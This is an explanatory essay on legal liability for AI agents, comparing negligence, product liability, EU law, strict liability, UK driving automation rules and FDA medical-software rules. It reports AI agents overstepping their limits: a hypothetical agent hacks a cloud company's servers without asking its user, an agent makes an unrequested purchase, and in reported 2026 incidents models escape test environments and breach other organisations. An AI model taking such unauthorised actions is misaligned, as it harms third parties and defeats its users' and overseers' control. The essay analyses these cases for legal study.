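A claimant who proves that the developer tested too little must still show that more testing would have prevented her injury. Gabriel Weil expects many claims to fail here because AI models are opaque. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax this requirement when the carelessness is clear. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a naval hospital gave a woman twice the maximum dose of a drug, and she developed a fatal lung disease. Nobody could be sure that the normal dose would have spared her. Guido Calabresi, by then a federal appeals judge, held that if an act is negligent because it makes a type of accident more likely, and that type of accident happens, a court may infer that the act caused it. The metformin patient could make the same argument, since nobody had tested the software on scanned letters.

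But liability also gives developers a reason not to look for dangers. Future claimants can use a worrying test result as evidence, and a company that knew of a danger and ignored it may owe punitive damages on top of compensation. Ramakrishnan doubts that strict liability would solve this, since proof of what the company knew would still increase awards. He concludes that regulators need the power to make developers investigate risks in advance.

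### The case for negligence

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence for foundation models, general-purpose models that can serve as speakers, tools or agents, because it covers so many kinds of conduct. The duty to take reasonable care can apply when a developer secures a dangerous model so poorly that a thief copies it, lends one to an outside tester without checking who works there, or runs one internally, as well as when a chatbot gives bad advice. A court therefore does not have to start by classifying the system.

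Ramakrishnan admits that negligence has gaps, and illustrates the largest with the example of a famous stock trader's escaped parrot. If the parrot says plausible things about the market, a stranger who loses money by following its tips cannot sue the trader. A customer defrauded by an AI sales agent is in the same position. Ramakrishnan would therefore have courts recognise a new duty to take care not to release agents that do things which would be crimes or deliberate wrongs if a person did them. The duty would also help a shopper whom a shop's automated security system wrongly locks in.

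The other proposed change concerns proof. When a model behaves in a clearly flawed way, Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer, without further evidence, that the developer was careless. A stronger version would make the developer prove that it had been careful.

This "behavioral malfunction doctrine" would cover a chatbot that encourages a user to harm himself, but it should help victims of agents more often than victims of bad advice. A plausible but mistaken diagnosis reveals little about the developer, because carefully built systems also make such mistakes, whereas an agent that takes a stranger's money has clearly malfunctioned. The metformin renewal is a harder case because the order looks normal until somebody finds the letter.

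### When nobody was careless

Weil also objects that some failures come from behaviour that current science cannot predict or prevent. Weil argues that the victim has no negligence claim if no reasonable precaution would have stopped the agent.

Ramakrishnan argues that releasing an AI system can itself be negligent. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it knows or should know is too harmful for anyone to use. In Ramakrishnan's view, a developer that argued in its defence that it could not control its own model would risk punitive damages. Ramakrishnan found no AI developer that had tried this defence in court. Developers in the cases examined argue that they took reasonable precautions.

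This answer works for systems that nobody should have released. But people hurt by a system that was worth releasing still bear the harm that remains after the developer has taken every worthwhile precaution, which was Weil's complaint about the Hand formula. Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine would compensate some of these people but not all of them, because a developer that has to prove it was careful will sometimes fail even though it was.

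### Are agents ordinary products?

Herbosch thinks legal scholars exaggerate how unusual AI is. On this view, agents mostly resemble traditional products, and the real difficulties come from very complex systems and from those that benefit people who never pay for them. The problem of proving causation has a precedent in medical malpractice, where courts have long had to decide whether a patient would have recovered with better treatment.

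American courts have not settled whether software is a product. A Missouri appeals court held in 2025 that the Lyft ride-hailing app is a product. In California, a federal judge allowed product liability claims over some features of social media platforms. A state judge there, handling similar cases, held that the platforms were not products but let the negligence claims continue.

If an agent is a product, the type of defect matters. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a cracked bolt, and an American manufacturer pays for the resulting injuries even if it was careful. A design defect is present in every copy. Herbosch would treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, which would make it easier to sue. Ramakrishnan thinks that the faults of a foundation model are probably not manufacturing defects, because they affect the whole product line.

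The better answer may depend on what the developer meant to build. If a supplier mislabelled thousands of scanned letters as blank pages, the renewal software departs from its developer's plan, much as a car built with bad steel departs from its design. If the developer left scanned letters out to save money, the plan itself is at fault.

### Confirmation steps, spending limits and undo functions

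California's standard jury instruction on design defects is unusually favourable to claimants. Once a claimant shows that the product's design was a substantial factor in harming her, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors consider how serious and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what cost and disadvantages that design would have had.

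A design without a confirmation step could fail this test. The step takes little work to build, and an agent that deletes files without asking poses obvious risks. But the company can reply that constant questions make an agent useless and that people click through them, as most of Anthropic's testers did. A jury is more likely to find a defect in an agent that never asks than in one that asks only before high-stakes or hard-to-reverse steps.

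Ramakrishnan reports that OpenAI's Operator agent bought $31 worth of eggs on its user's credit card without any instruction that justified the purchase. Few people would set a spending limit low enough to prevent that, so the design also has to separate looking for eggs from buying them. Even if the lack of a limit is a defect, American product liability seldom compensates purely economic loss, so someone whose agent orders 500 unwanted office chairs will usually have to rely on contract or consumer law.

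The case for requiring an undo function is strongest where software deletes data, since keeping deleted files for a week costs little. Medicine is harder, because holding every prescription renewal for a day could harm a patient who has run out of insulin. A good design might delay routine orders and send urgent ones straight to a person.

These omissions would not usually be defects in software that only advises, because the user confirms each step and spends the money herself, and can change her mind before doing either. The product includes the permissions and controls around the model, so the same model can be part of a sound product when it advises and a defective one when it acts.

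Product liability law is less suitable when the company's staff are at fault. Suppose a developer's software flags suspicious activity by its AI agents, and an employee ignores the alerts. The software worked, so it is hard to say that anyone should have designed it differently. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law suits such cases better, because a jury can consider the testing, design and monitoring together.

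### Users and outsiders

Herbosch contrasts a driver who decides to use an autonomous vehicle with a hospital patient who does not know that AI is involved in her treatment. The driver can read the warnings, compare products and choose when to switch the system on, so there is a good case for reducing her damages if she misuses it. The patient can do none of these things. An agent puts many more people in the patient's position, because it deals with shops, websites and other people's accounts on its user's behalf.

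One American test for design defects, whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, gives such outsiders little protection. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), people harmed by the Oklahoma City bombing sued a company over the fertiliser used in the bomb. A federal appeals court rejected the claim, partly because the plaintiffs could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. An AI agent that gets its user a restaurant table by evading the booking site's limits may likewise meet all the user's expectations and still harm the site. A test based on what the public is entitled to expect would protect outsiders better.

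### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and applies to products placed on the EU market or put into service after 9 December 2026, as IMDA notes. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant does not have to prove carelessness, and the manufacturer remains responsible for defects in the updates it controls. Free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt.

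The Directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses or if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use. It can also presume a defect when the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, provided the claimant shows a defect is likely. But a manufacturer can generally escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Developers of unpredictable agents will surely try this defence. It should fail when the general danger was well known, even if the particular mistake was unexpected.

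The Directive's exclusions matter more for agents than for most products. Under the Directive, people, but not companies, can claim compensation for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage, and the loss or corruption of data. It does not cover damage to the defective product itself, to property used only for professional purposes, or to data used professionally. Purely economic loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination are not grounds for a claim on their own.

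A patient in Hamburg whose renewal software causes lactic acidosis could therefore claim under the Directive, and so could a family whose agent deletes its photographs. A firm that lost its business database, as PocketOS did, could not claim, and neither could someone whose agent merely spends €600 on the wrong tablets. They would have to claim under contract, national tort law or data protection law. The Directive gives strong protection against software that injures people, but much less against errors by office agents.

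### Judging the machine as a person

The law professor Ryan Abbott, in *The Reasonable Robot* (2020), proposes that courts judge a machine's act as they would a person's. If a self-driving car hits a child, the jury would consider whether a reasonable driver would have braked in time, not how the manufacturer designed the car. The manufacturer pays if the car did worse than that driver. Abbott would apply this standard to machines that take over human jobs. He thinks it is more lenient than strict liability for defective products, and he wants to use it to encourage safer automation. Once machines are safer than people and practical to use, he would judge people by what a machine would have done.

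This would simplify the metformin patient's case. She would have to show that a reasonable doctor would have opened the letter, but she would not need the developer's test records. If the software had only advised, a court would compare it with a competent assistant, who might have done enough by mentioning that a letter was waiting.

Ramakrishnan objects that such proposals amount to strict liability, because a company would pay for its machine's unreasonable act even if the company had been careful. They can also let a careless company escape liability. Suppose a model tells a user that a poisonous mushroom is edible. A court might call the model negligent if it invented the answer. But if the model copied the answer from a bad database that its developer chose for it, the model arguably behaved as a reasonable assistant would.

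The comparison with humans may also weaken as people come to depend on the machine. If nearly every clinic uses the same renewal software, following it will be ordinary human practice, and courts will judge the software by a standard based on its own output. Some new roles never had a human equivalent. Ramakrishnan gives the example of an assistant that runs everything in a house and accidentally burns it down.

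Abbott's standard could also discourage the safer automation it is meant to promote. Suppose doctors injure 50 patients in every 10,000 renewals, and 20 of those injuries result from carelessness. Software injures 25, but 22 of those injuries involve letters that any careful doctor would have read. The software halves the injuries, yet its developer would pay for two more than the doctors did. A human benchmark is useful evidence when an agent takes over a familiar job, but it works badly as the only standard.

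### Strict liability and useful systems

Weil would make developers strictly liable for certain dangers of advanced AI. American law already imposes strict liability for a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. Extending the rule to AI models would be a large step for a court, because the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* excludes activities in common use, and courts have generally refused to apply the rule to companies that only sell a dangerous item.

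Ramakrishnan's main objection is that strict liability makes developers pay for all the harm their models do, although they receive only part of the benefit. Suppose a million people ask a chatbot how much of a common medicine is safe. Its answers prevent 200 hospital stays, a benefit worth $2 million, but one person misuses the information and suffers $1 million of harm. The answers do $1 million more good than harm. But if the developer earns only $10,000 from them and has to pay for the harm, it will train the chatbot to refuse the question.

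Weil replies that governments should subsidise AI that benefits the public. Ramakrishnan points out that a general subsidy would not solve this problem, because the developer could take the money and still refuse to answer. The government would have to pay for answers to particular questions, which is hardly practical.

This objection to strict liability is a good one for advice, and Ramakrishnan's examples mostly involve models that inform, teach, diagnose or write code. It is weaker for many actions. A clinic pays for each prescription renewal, so the developer can charge for more of the benefit, although patients who get their tablets sooner also gain. The objection is weakest for actions that no user wants. Making a developer pay when its agent breaks into a stranger's server discourages very little useful activity, unless agents become so cautious that they refuse legitimate work. Ramakrishnan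 accepts that limiting strict liability to egregious malfunctions might largely avoid the objection. The objection's relative weakness for actions gives lawmakers a better reason to treat acting systems differently than the general idea that acting is riskier.

### Harm larger than the developer

Ramakrishnan also argues that strict liability works worse than negligence when the possible harm exceeds what a developer could pay. The example is a company worth $5 billion that has three possible safety programmes for a model that might cause a $200 billion catastrophe. The last two columns follow from those figures, since the company can lose at most $5 billion.

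| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Company's expected loss | Total cost to company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $205 million |

Under strict liability, a company that cares only about money chooses the basic programme. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives it a significant incentive to do more, because a careful company may escape liability. Ramakrishnan is right about the advanced programme. If a court would certainly accept that programme as reasonable, it costs the company $50 million in total, less than $60 million.

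It does not work for the comprehensive programme, which costs $200 million even if it protects the company completely from lawsuits. Yet the Hand formula requires that programme, because it costs $150 million more than the advanced one and prevents a further $800 million of expected harm. If a court applied the formula accurately, the company would have no financial reason to meet the standard and would go back to the basic programme. So neither rule is enough when the possible harm far exceeds what the developer can pay. Weil has proposed punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes, so that a company pays for the risk while it still has money. Ramakrishnan prefers regulation before release.

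### Singapore's computer-use agent

IMDA's paper uses an invented hacking case to show how fault and strict liability would work for an ordinary consumer. Alice uses a personal assistant from Company Y, an agent that can operate a computer screen as a person does. She always tells it to ask her before any sensitive or high-impact step. She instructs it to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. The details it needs are in a document hosted by Z, a cloud company whose service is down for maintenance, so the agent breaks into Z's servers to get them. The break-in causes Z more downtime and makes other customers' documents public, and some of those customers lose money to identity thieves.

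According to the agent's recorded reasoning, this was a high-impact step that needed Alice's permission, but she was asleep and the class might fill up.

| Issue | Liability for fault | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Whom can Z and its customers sue? | Anyone who owed them a duty and was careless | The companies that the law names |
| What must they prove about Y? | That it tested or restricted the agent too little | That its agent caused the loss |
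| Does Alice pay? | Only if a reasonable non-technical user would have done more | No, unless the law includes users |
| Do Y's warnings help it? | They may limit its duty or count as part of its care | Not against outsiders, who never saw them |
| Who bears the loss if everyone was careful? | Z and its customers | The named companies |

On a fault basis, IMDA's group thought that Y could reasonably have tested whether the agent followed instructions and whether it tended to act illegally. The model's developer could have trained it to obey users and told Y about any remaining weaknesses. The company that supplied the browser tool has a better defence, because the tool worked as intended. Alice also has a good defence, because she gave sensible instructions and constant monitoring would defeat the purpose of an assistant that books classes while she sleeps.

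The log looks like strong evidence that a stricter instruction from Alice would have made no difference, but IMDA's paper warns that a model's written reasoning may not accurately reflect how it reached its decision. Z and its customers would also have to show that this type of harm was foreseeable. Some of the group saw hacking as an abnormal escalation of a booking task, while others argued that agents are known to be unpredictable, so anyone who builds or uses one accepts that risk. The second view is too broad if it makes every possible harm foreseeable. But a court could reasonably say that a company that lets an agent act on other people's websites should expect some unauthorised access.

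Strict liability would avoid most of this. The model developer, Y and any business that deployed the agent could share liability, and one of them could compensate the victims at once and recover contributions from the rest later. The companies would still have the technical argument, but at their own expense, and the person whose identity was stolen would not have to wait for the result.

The group objected that companies might face open-ended claims and that users might become careless. Some members also worried that the rule would treat companies that invest in safety the same as those that do not. This worry is overstated, because a safer company has fewer accidents to pay for. Open-ended claims are a more serious problem. An agent can expose a million people's records in a night, and insurers may refuse to cover losses they cannot estimate.

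One suggestion was to limit liability by distance from the agent. Suppose Z loses $400,000 and 3,000 of its customers lose $1,000 each. If the rule covers only the agent's direct victim, the companies pay Z its $400,000 and the customers get nothing for their $3 million. A cap on total liability would at least let everyone recover something. With a cap of $1.7 million, each victim would recover half of their loss.

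If Alice's software had only advised her, it could have told her that Z's service was down, and she would have booked late or missed the class. Even if it had suggested breaking in, she would have had to decide to commit a crime, and a court would have had good reason to blame her. When the agent acts on its own, Alice makes no such decision, so courts need another basis for assigning the loss.

### When developers' tests reached other companies

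In the summer of 2026, similar break-ins happened with no one in Alice's role. Stan (2026), in *AI agents are breaking into companies on their own*, reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments, reached the open internet and breached other organisations. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published that September, explains that the company's models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to real systems. The models then discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

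Any liability for these incidents would fall on the developer, which built the model, ran the test and controlled the connection to the internet. No customer had chosen to use the agent, and the victims had not agreed to take part. Stan writes that the law would be clear if a person had done the same thing, but that nobody can yet say who is liable for an autonomous agent. That is too pessimistic about these incidents, where the uncertainty is about which losses the victims can recover and what they have to prove.

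Product liability is a poor fit because American law generally requires a sale or other commercial distribution, and a developer testing its own model has not distributed it. The EU Directive would not help a hacked company either, because only individuals can claim under it.

Negligence does apply, as Ramakrishnan argues about harm from models that developers use internally. A claimant could say that the developer should have checked the connection, limited what the model could reach and watched the test closely enough to stop it. Another developer's similar mistake would be no excuse, for the reason Hand gave about the tugs' radios. Each disclosure also makes the next escape easier to foresee. The harder issue in the United States is the type of loss. If the victim spends $2 million investigating a breach that damaged nothing, a court may call that purely economic loss. Ramakrishnan's proposed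 duty would help, because a person who deliberately entered the system would have committed a crime.

Abbott's test gives a less satisfactory answer. A human security tester who had been told that the targets were simulated might reasonably attack them until the evidence suggested otherwise. If the machine behaved as well as that tester, the developer would owe nothing under Abbott's human benchmark, even though the developer had set up the security exercise badly. The victim would still need an ordinary negligence claim to hold the developer liable for that mistake.

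These incidents are a strong case for strict liability. The developer can contain its tests far more easily than every company on the internet can prepare for them, and there is no user whom strict liability might make careless. Testing benefits the public by revealing dangers before release, but a developer can get most of that benefit without accessing strangers' servers.

Regulators have taken an interest in the incidents. The FTC has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI and reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, CBS News reported in October 2026. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts such tests outside the EU's AI Act, The Next Web reported in October. Such investigations can lead to fines or new safeguards,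 but they are not designed to compensate the companies whose systems the agents entered.

Strict liability could also make future escapes harder to discover. A developer that must pay whenever its agent enters another company's system has a reason to keep quiet if the victim has not noticed. Developers have the same reason under a negligence rule, but careful ones have less to fear from admitting what happened. A law imposing strict liability for escaped tests would therefore need to require developers to report them promptly, and the penalty for not reporting would have to exceed the compensation they could avoid by staying silent.

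## How driving and medical rules treat the step from assistance to autonomy

Carmakers and medical software companies were moving from assistance to autonomy years before anyone sold AI agents for office work, so regulators in both fields have already had to decide what changes when a person stops checking the machine.

### Level 2 and level 3

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from level 0 to level 5. At level 2 (driver assistance), the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must constantly watch the road and correct the car's mistakes. At level 3 (conditional automation), the system does all the driving within stated limits, such as slow motorway traffic. The person may look away but must take over when alerted. A level 4 car can bring itself to a safe stop if nobody takes over.

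The levels describe who is supposed to be watching the road, so a good level 2 system may drive better than a poor level 3 one. Tesla's Autopilot is level 2, and Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which German regulators approved in 2021, is level 3.

Even a level 2 car is an acting system, because nobody approves each turn of the wheel. Its driver is "on the loop", watching and ready to step in. The important distinction in driving is therefore whether the machine acts with or without supervision.

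### The user in charge

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which covers Great Britain, separates assistance from autonomy without using the SAE levels. A vehicle travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". A vehicle passes the Act's self-driving test if it has a feature that is designed to let it travel autonomously and can do so safely and legally. A car can pass the test for motorways but not for city streets.

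Somebody who sits in such a car and could take control, but isn't controlling it, is the "user-in-charge". Under Part 2 of the Act, she commits no offence through the way the car drives, even if it runs a red light while she is reading. But she still has to be sober and hold a licence, and she can be guilty of an offence if she leaves the car parked illegally or tampers with it so that it drives itself where it shouldn't.

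The Act sets detailed rules for how the car hands control back to its user. The car must issue a demand that any lawful user, including a disabled user, can perceive, and must give her enough time to prepare. It must keep driving safely in the meantime, alert her again when the time runs out, and respond safely if she does nothing. Her immunity ends with that period, although she is not liable for an offence that results from the car's failure to respond safely. Nor is she liable if the car hands over when a collision is already unavoidable, provided that she then drives as well as a careful and competent driver could. Clinics have no comparable rule on how much time a doctor needs before her approval of a renewal should count.

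Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company with general responsibility for ensuring the vehicle continues to pass the test. The company must be reputable, competent and financially sound. If a journey has no user in charge, a licensed operator must also detect and respond to problems. The UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* gives breakdowns and roadworthiness as examples of the operator's work.

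Under the Act, the user's criminal liability mostly disappears instead of moving to the manufacturer or software developer. The company faces regulatory penalties, including suspension of its authorisation, and its own offences mainly concern false or missing safety information. Interface's policy brief *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) overstates the change in liability when it describes the company as directly liable for offences that result from the way the car drives.

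Interface also proposes five levels of autonomy for AI agents, with liability moving from user to developer as the user's control falls. The general idea is sound, but a single level for a whole office agent would be much cruder than a car's authorisation, which specifies where and how each feature may operate. It would also be cruder than Yao's step-by-step classification.

Most of this British scheme has not started. On 11 June 2026, the provisions on authorisation, the company's responsibilities and the user's immunity were still not in force. Two small changes had applied since January, extending existing offences about tampering and unsuitable parts to software. Most of the rules on permits for automated passenger services took effect on 15 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*. Restrictions on how companies market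 automated vehicles start on 7 January 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*. In 2025 the government planned to have the remaining regulations ready by the second half of 2027.

### A careful and competent driver

The transport secretary cannot authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament have approved a statement of safety principles. The Act requires those principles to aim for vehicles that are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for safer roads overall.

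In June 2026 the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026) proposed setting the standard at "equivalent", meaning equivalent to what British law already expects of a motorist. This is higher than the average standard of driving, because the average includes drunk drivers. Britain would keep the human standard for cars but change who has to meet it.

Some people wanted a higher standard. When an earlier government proposed a similar standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it, some because they thought it too low and others because they doubted that vehicles could meet it. The department now argues that a higher standard would delay useful vehicles and that nobody has defined one. Two possible benchmarks weaken the second argument. A participant in the department's public workshops suggested the advanced driving exam. For automated lane-keeping, the Dutch vehicle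 authority is considering a test that compares the system with somebody good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

The department also rejected a numerical target, such as a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Early British trials will be too small to show whether a vehicle meets such a target, crash rates vary with the type of road, and collision statistics are available only after the authorisation decision. The department proposes instead to judge how a vehicle behaves, including how it anticipates hazards, adapts to the weather and treats cyclists.

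An examiner can test behaviour before a vehicle goes on sale, but a vehicle can pass every test and still have a fault that appears once in a million miles. The department expects vehicles that behave correctly to make roads safer overall, and only the annual monitoring that the Act requires can confirm this.

Two of the ten draft principles deal with problems that don't show up in averages. One is that vehicles should avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users. The other is that any comparison with human drivers must use British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding, in comparable places and conditions.

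### The insurer pays first

An older statute, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, governs compensation for accidents. Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing* (2026) notes that it is already in force. If an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the injured person, who does not have to prove that anyone was careless or that the car was defective. Even the person in the driver's seat can claim, unless the accident happened entirely because she carelessly let the car drive itself when she should not have. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

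Suppose a self-driving car injures a cyclist, who loses £300,000. The insurer pays her, then spends two years arguing with the manufacturer about what a sensor recorded. If the insurer proves a defect, the manufacturer reimburses it; otherwise, the insurer spreads the loss across its customers' premiums. The cyclist keeps her money either way. The rule determines who pays her, but it doesn't change how careful the manufacturer has to be, because the insurer's claim still depends on ordinary negligence or product liability law.

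The rule has had little practical effect so far. It applies only to vehicles on an official list, and the government had listed none when Parliament passed the 2024 Act.

Interface recommends a similar arrangement for AI agents. It would suit prescription renewals fairly well, because clinics already carry insurance and the possible injuries are familiar. It would be harder to apply to office agents, because the losses they might cause are less predictable. Car insurance is also compulsory, and a scheme for agents would help few victims if the riskiest users could opt out.

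### *Benavides v Tesla*

At level 2 the driver is legally expected to supervise, and a Florida case shows who is liable when he doesn't. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near Key Largo with Autopilot engaged. He had pressed the accelerator, taking the car to 62 mph and overriding Autopilot's 45 mph limit for that road. He dropped his phone, and as he bent down to find it, the car went through a T-junction and hit a parked SUV, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured.

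McGee's carelessness was obvious. He told the police that he had looked down, and he later agreed that watching for stop signs was his job. If he had looked up, he could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away. Tesla argued that he was the only real cause of the crash.

Judge Beth Bloom of the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida rejected that argument in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (June 2025). She reasoned that an injury can have more than one legal cause, and that there was evidence Autopilot's design had encouraged McGee to rely on it too much. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the SUV and a pedestrian, but it sounded no alarm and did not brake. Tesla's manual restricted the automatic steering to highways and limited-access roads, yet the software let drivers use it on a two-lane country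 road. In three months, Autopilot had recorded 23 "strikeouts" against McGee for inattention. He often responded by stopping, shifting into park and back into drive, and switching Autopilot on again. Tesla had records of this but did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot.

Bloom let only some of the claims go to trial. She dismissed the claim that Tesla had negligently misrepresented what Autopilot could do and that McGee had relied on it, because Florida law requires the claimants themselves to have relied on the statement. California's courts did not require this of the student in *Randi W.* Under Florida's rule, a patient who never saw the software's recommendation might have to sue over its design instead. Bloom also dismissed the manufacturing defect claim, since nobody had shown that this car's software differed from what Tesla intended. She was not persuaded by the claimants'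 suggestion that mistakes in developing AI might count as manufacturing defects.

The claims over design and warnings survived. Tesla argued that it had no duty to warn about a danger as obvious as not watching the road. Bloom thought the issue was whether drivers would find it obvious that they could not trust Autopilot to avoid a collision. McGee had thought of Autopilot as a "copilot", and a significant number of consumers in Tesla's surveys believed the name meant the car could drive itself.

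In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee, who had already settled, 67% responsible. Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes the case as the first of its kind in which the victim was a third party. Benavides Leon and Angulo had not chosen to use Autopilot, and no warning on the car's screen could have helped them.

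Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the federal appeals court to overturn the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), still listed the appeal as pending in August.

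The Chamber, a business lobby, and three trade associations supported Tesla in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). The brief argues that the jury punished Tesla for leaving out three features that were not customary in 2019: a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was watching the road, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. Florida law judges a design by what was technically possible when the manufacturer made the product. The Chamber warns that manufacturers may add no safety features if adding one makes them liable for leaving out others.

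That argument is strongest for the braking. A car that brakes for objects beside the road will sometimes brake for nothing, and the car behind may hit it. The argument is weak for the other two features, because General Motors had since 2017 been selling a system that worked only on mapped highways and monitored the driver's eyes with a camera. The brief also describes McGee as overriding every safety feature in the car, but both sides had accepted before trial that Autopilot was still engaged to some degree.

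Even if Tesla wins on appeal, the ruling that sent the case to trial shows why having a human supervisor does not automatically protect the manufacturer from liability. McGee had a clear view of the road and could brake, so he was better placed to supervise than a doctor with six seconds for each renewal. The jury still assigned a third of the responsibility to Tesla, whose design had made him less likely to watch the road.

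### Driverless crash records

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. The Department for Transport cites peer-reviewed research by the company covering 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. Compared with human drivers, its cars had 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury, 92% fewer that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. By September 2025 Waymo's published total had reached 127 million miles, with about 91% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death.

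A separate study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. Claims are a useful check because they do not depend on police records, although Waymo supplied the data for this study too.

These differences are large and unlikely to be due to chance. They are weaker evidence about deaths, because Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for every road death, so only one or two would be expected in 127 million miles. The figures also come from one company in places it chose, and the department cautions that other operators may do better or worse.

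The comparison is mostly with average drivers, while the British standard refers to careful ones. In 2022, Waymo tried the harder comparison by simulating an ideal driver who was never impaired and always looking at the danger. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, the ideal driver avoided 62.5% of the collisions and Waymo's software avoided 75%. The result is encouraging, but Waymo built both the simulation and the ideal driver.

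A fleet with a good average safety record can also keep making a mistake that no careful driver would repeat. In late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses about 20 times. Some of these incidents happened after Waymo had updated its software to prevent them, and the company issued a recall that December. A bus driver who saw one person do this 20 times in a term would expect that person to lose their licence, however few crashes they had caused.

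### When a clinician can review the basis

American medical regulation draws its line somewhere else. Software meant for diagnosing or treating patients is usually a medical device, so its developer must satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions. To qualify, the software has to meet four conditions:

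- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as scans or heart traces.
- It displays or analyses medical information.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not a patient.
- It lets that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

The clinic's software might qualify for the exemption if it shows the doctor the dose, the prescribing rule it applied, and the date and value of the last kidney test. It would be much less likely to qualify if it showed only "stable, renew". If it sends the renewal itself, it cannot qualify, because no professional receives a recommendation to review.

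The FDA explains how it applies these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, which it revised in January 2026. Under the 2022 version, software that produced one specific recommendation instead of a list of options generally counted as a device. Under the revision, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The agency could reverse this enforcement policy without Congress changing the law.

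The revision makes some sense. If a patient's kidneys have failed, a list of alternatives to "stop metformin" would waste the doctor's time. But a single recommendation is the easiest kind to accept without thinking, so the information shown with it matters more. The FDA has advised developers to describe the data behind their software in plain language and to point out missing information about the patient. A notice that three scanned documents are unread would follow the second part of that advice.

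The exemption generally doesn't cover software for urgent decisions, because a clinician in an emergency has no time to review its recommendations. A sepsis alarm is therefore likely to count as a device, even though a doctor decides how to respond. The same reasoning would apply to a doctor who has half an hour to review eighty renewals, but the exemption depends on what the developer intends the professional to do, and the FDA does not monitor how each clinic uses the product. A developer can therefore honestly design software for careful review and sell it to a clinic that allows only six seconds for each review.

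### Informing, driving and deciding

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, took a more gradual approach in *Software as a Medical Device* (2014). Its framework ranks software from category I, the lowest risk, to category IV, based on how serious the patient's condition is and how important the software's contribution is.

| Patient's situation | Informs a decision | Drives a decision | Treats or diagnoses |
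|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | II | III | IV |
| Serious | I | II | III |
| Not serious | I | I | II |

Software that informs a decision supplies options or background. Software that drives a decision guides what the clinician does next, for instance by sorting patients by urgency. Software in the last column produces output that somebody will use to treat or diagnose the patient immediately or soon. If the metformin patient's situation is serious, a summary of her chart would be in category I, a recommendation that steers the doctor towards renewal in category II, and automatic renewal in category III.

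The forum's framework is not law, though regulators have drawn on it. Its columns separate software by how much the decision depends on it, not simply by whether it advises or acts. Software that diagnoses a stroke therefore belongs in category IV even if a doctor gives the treatment. The degree of dependence was also what counted in *SCHUFA*.

### The retinal screening trial

In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first medical AI system allowed to make a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the result. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary doctor's surgery photograph the patient's eyes, and the software recommends either a referral to a specialist or another screening in a year.

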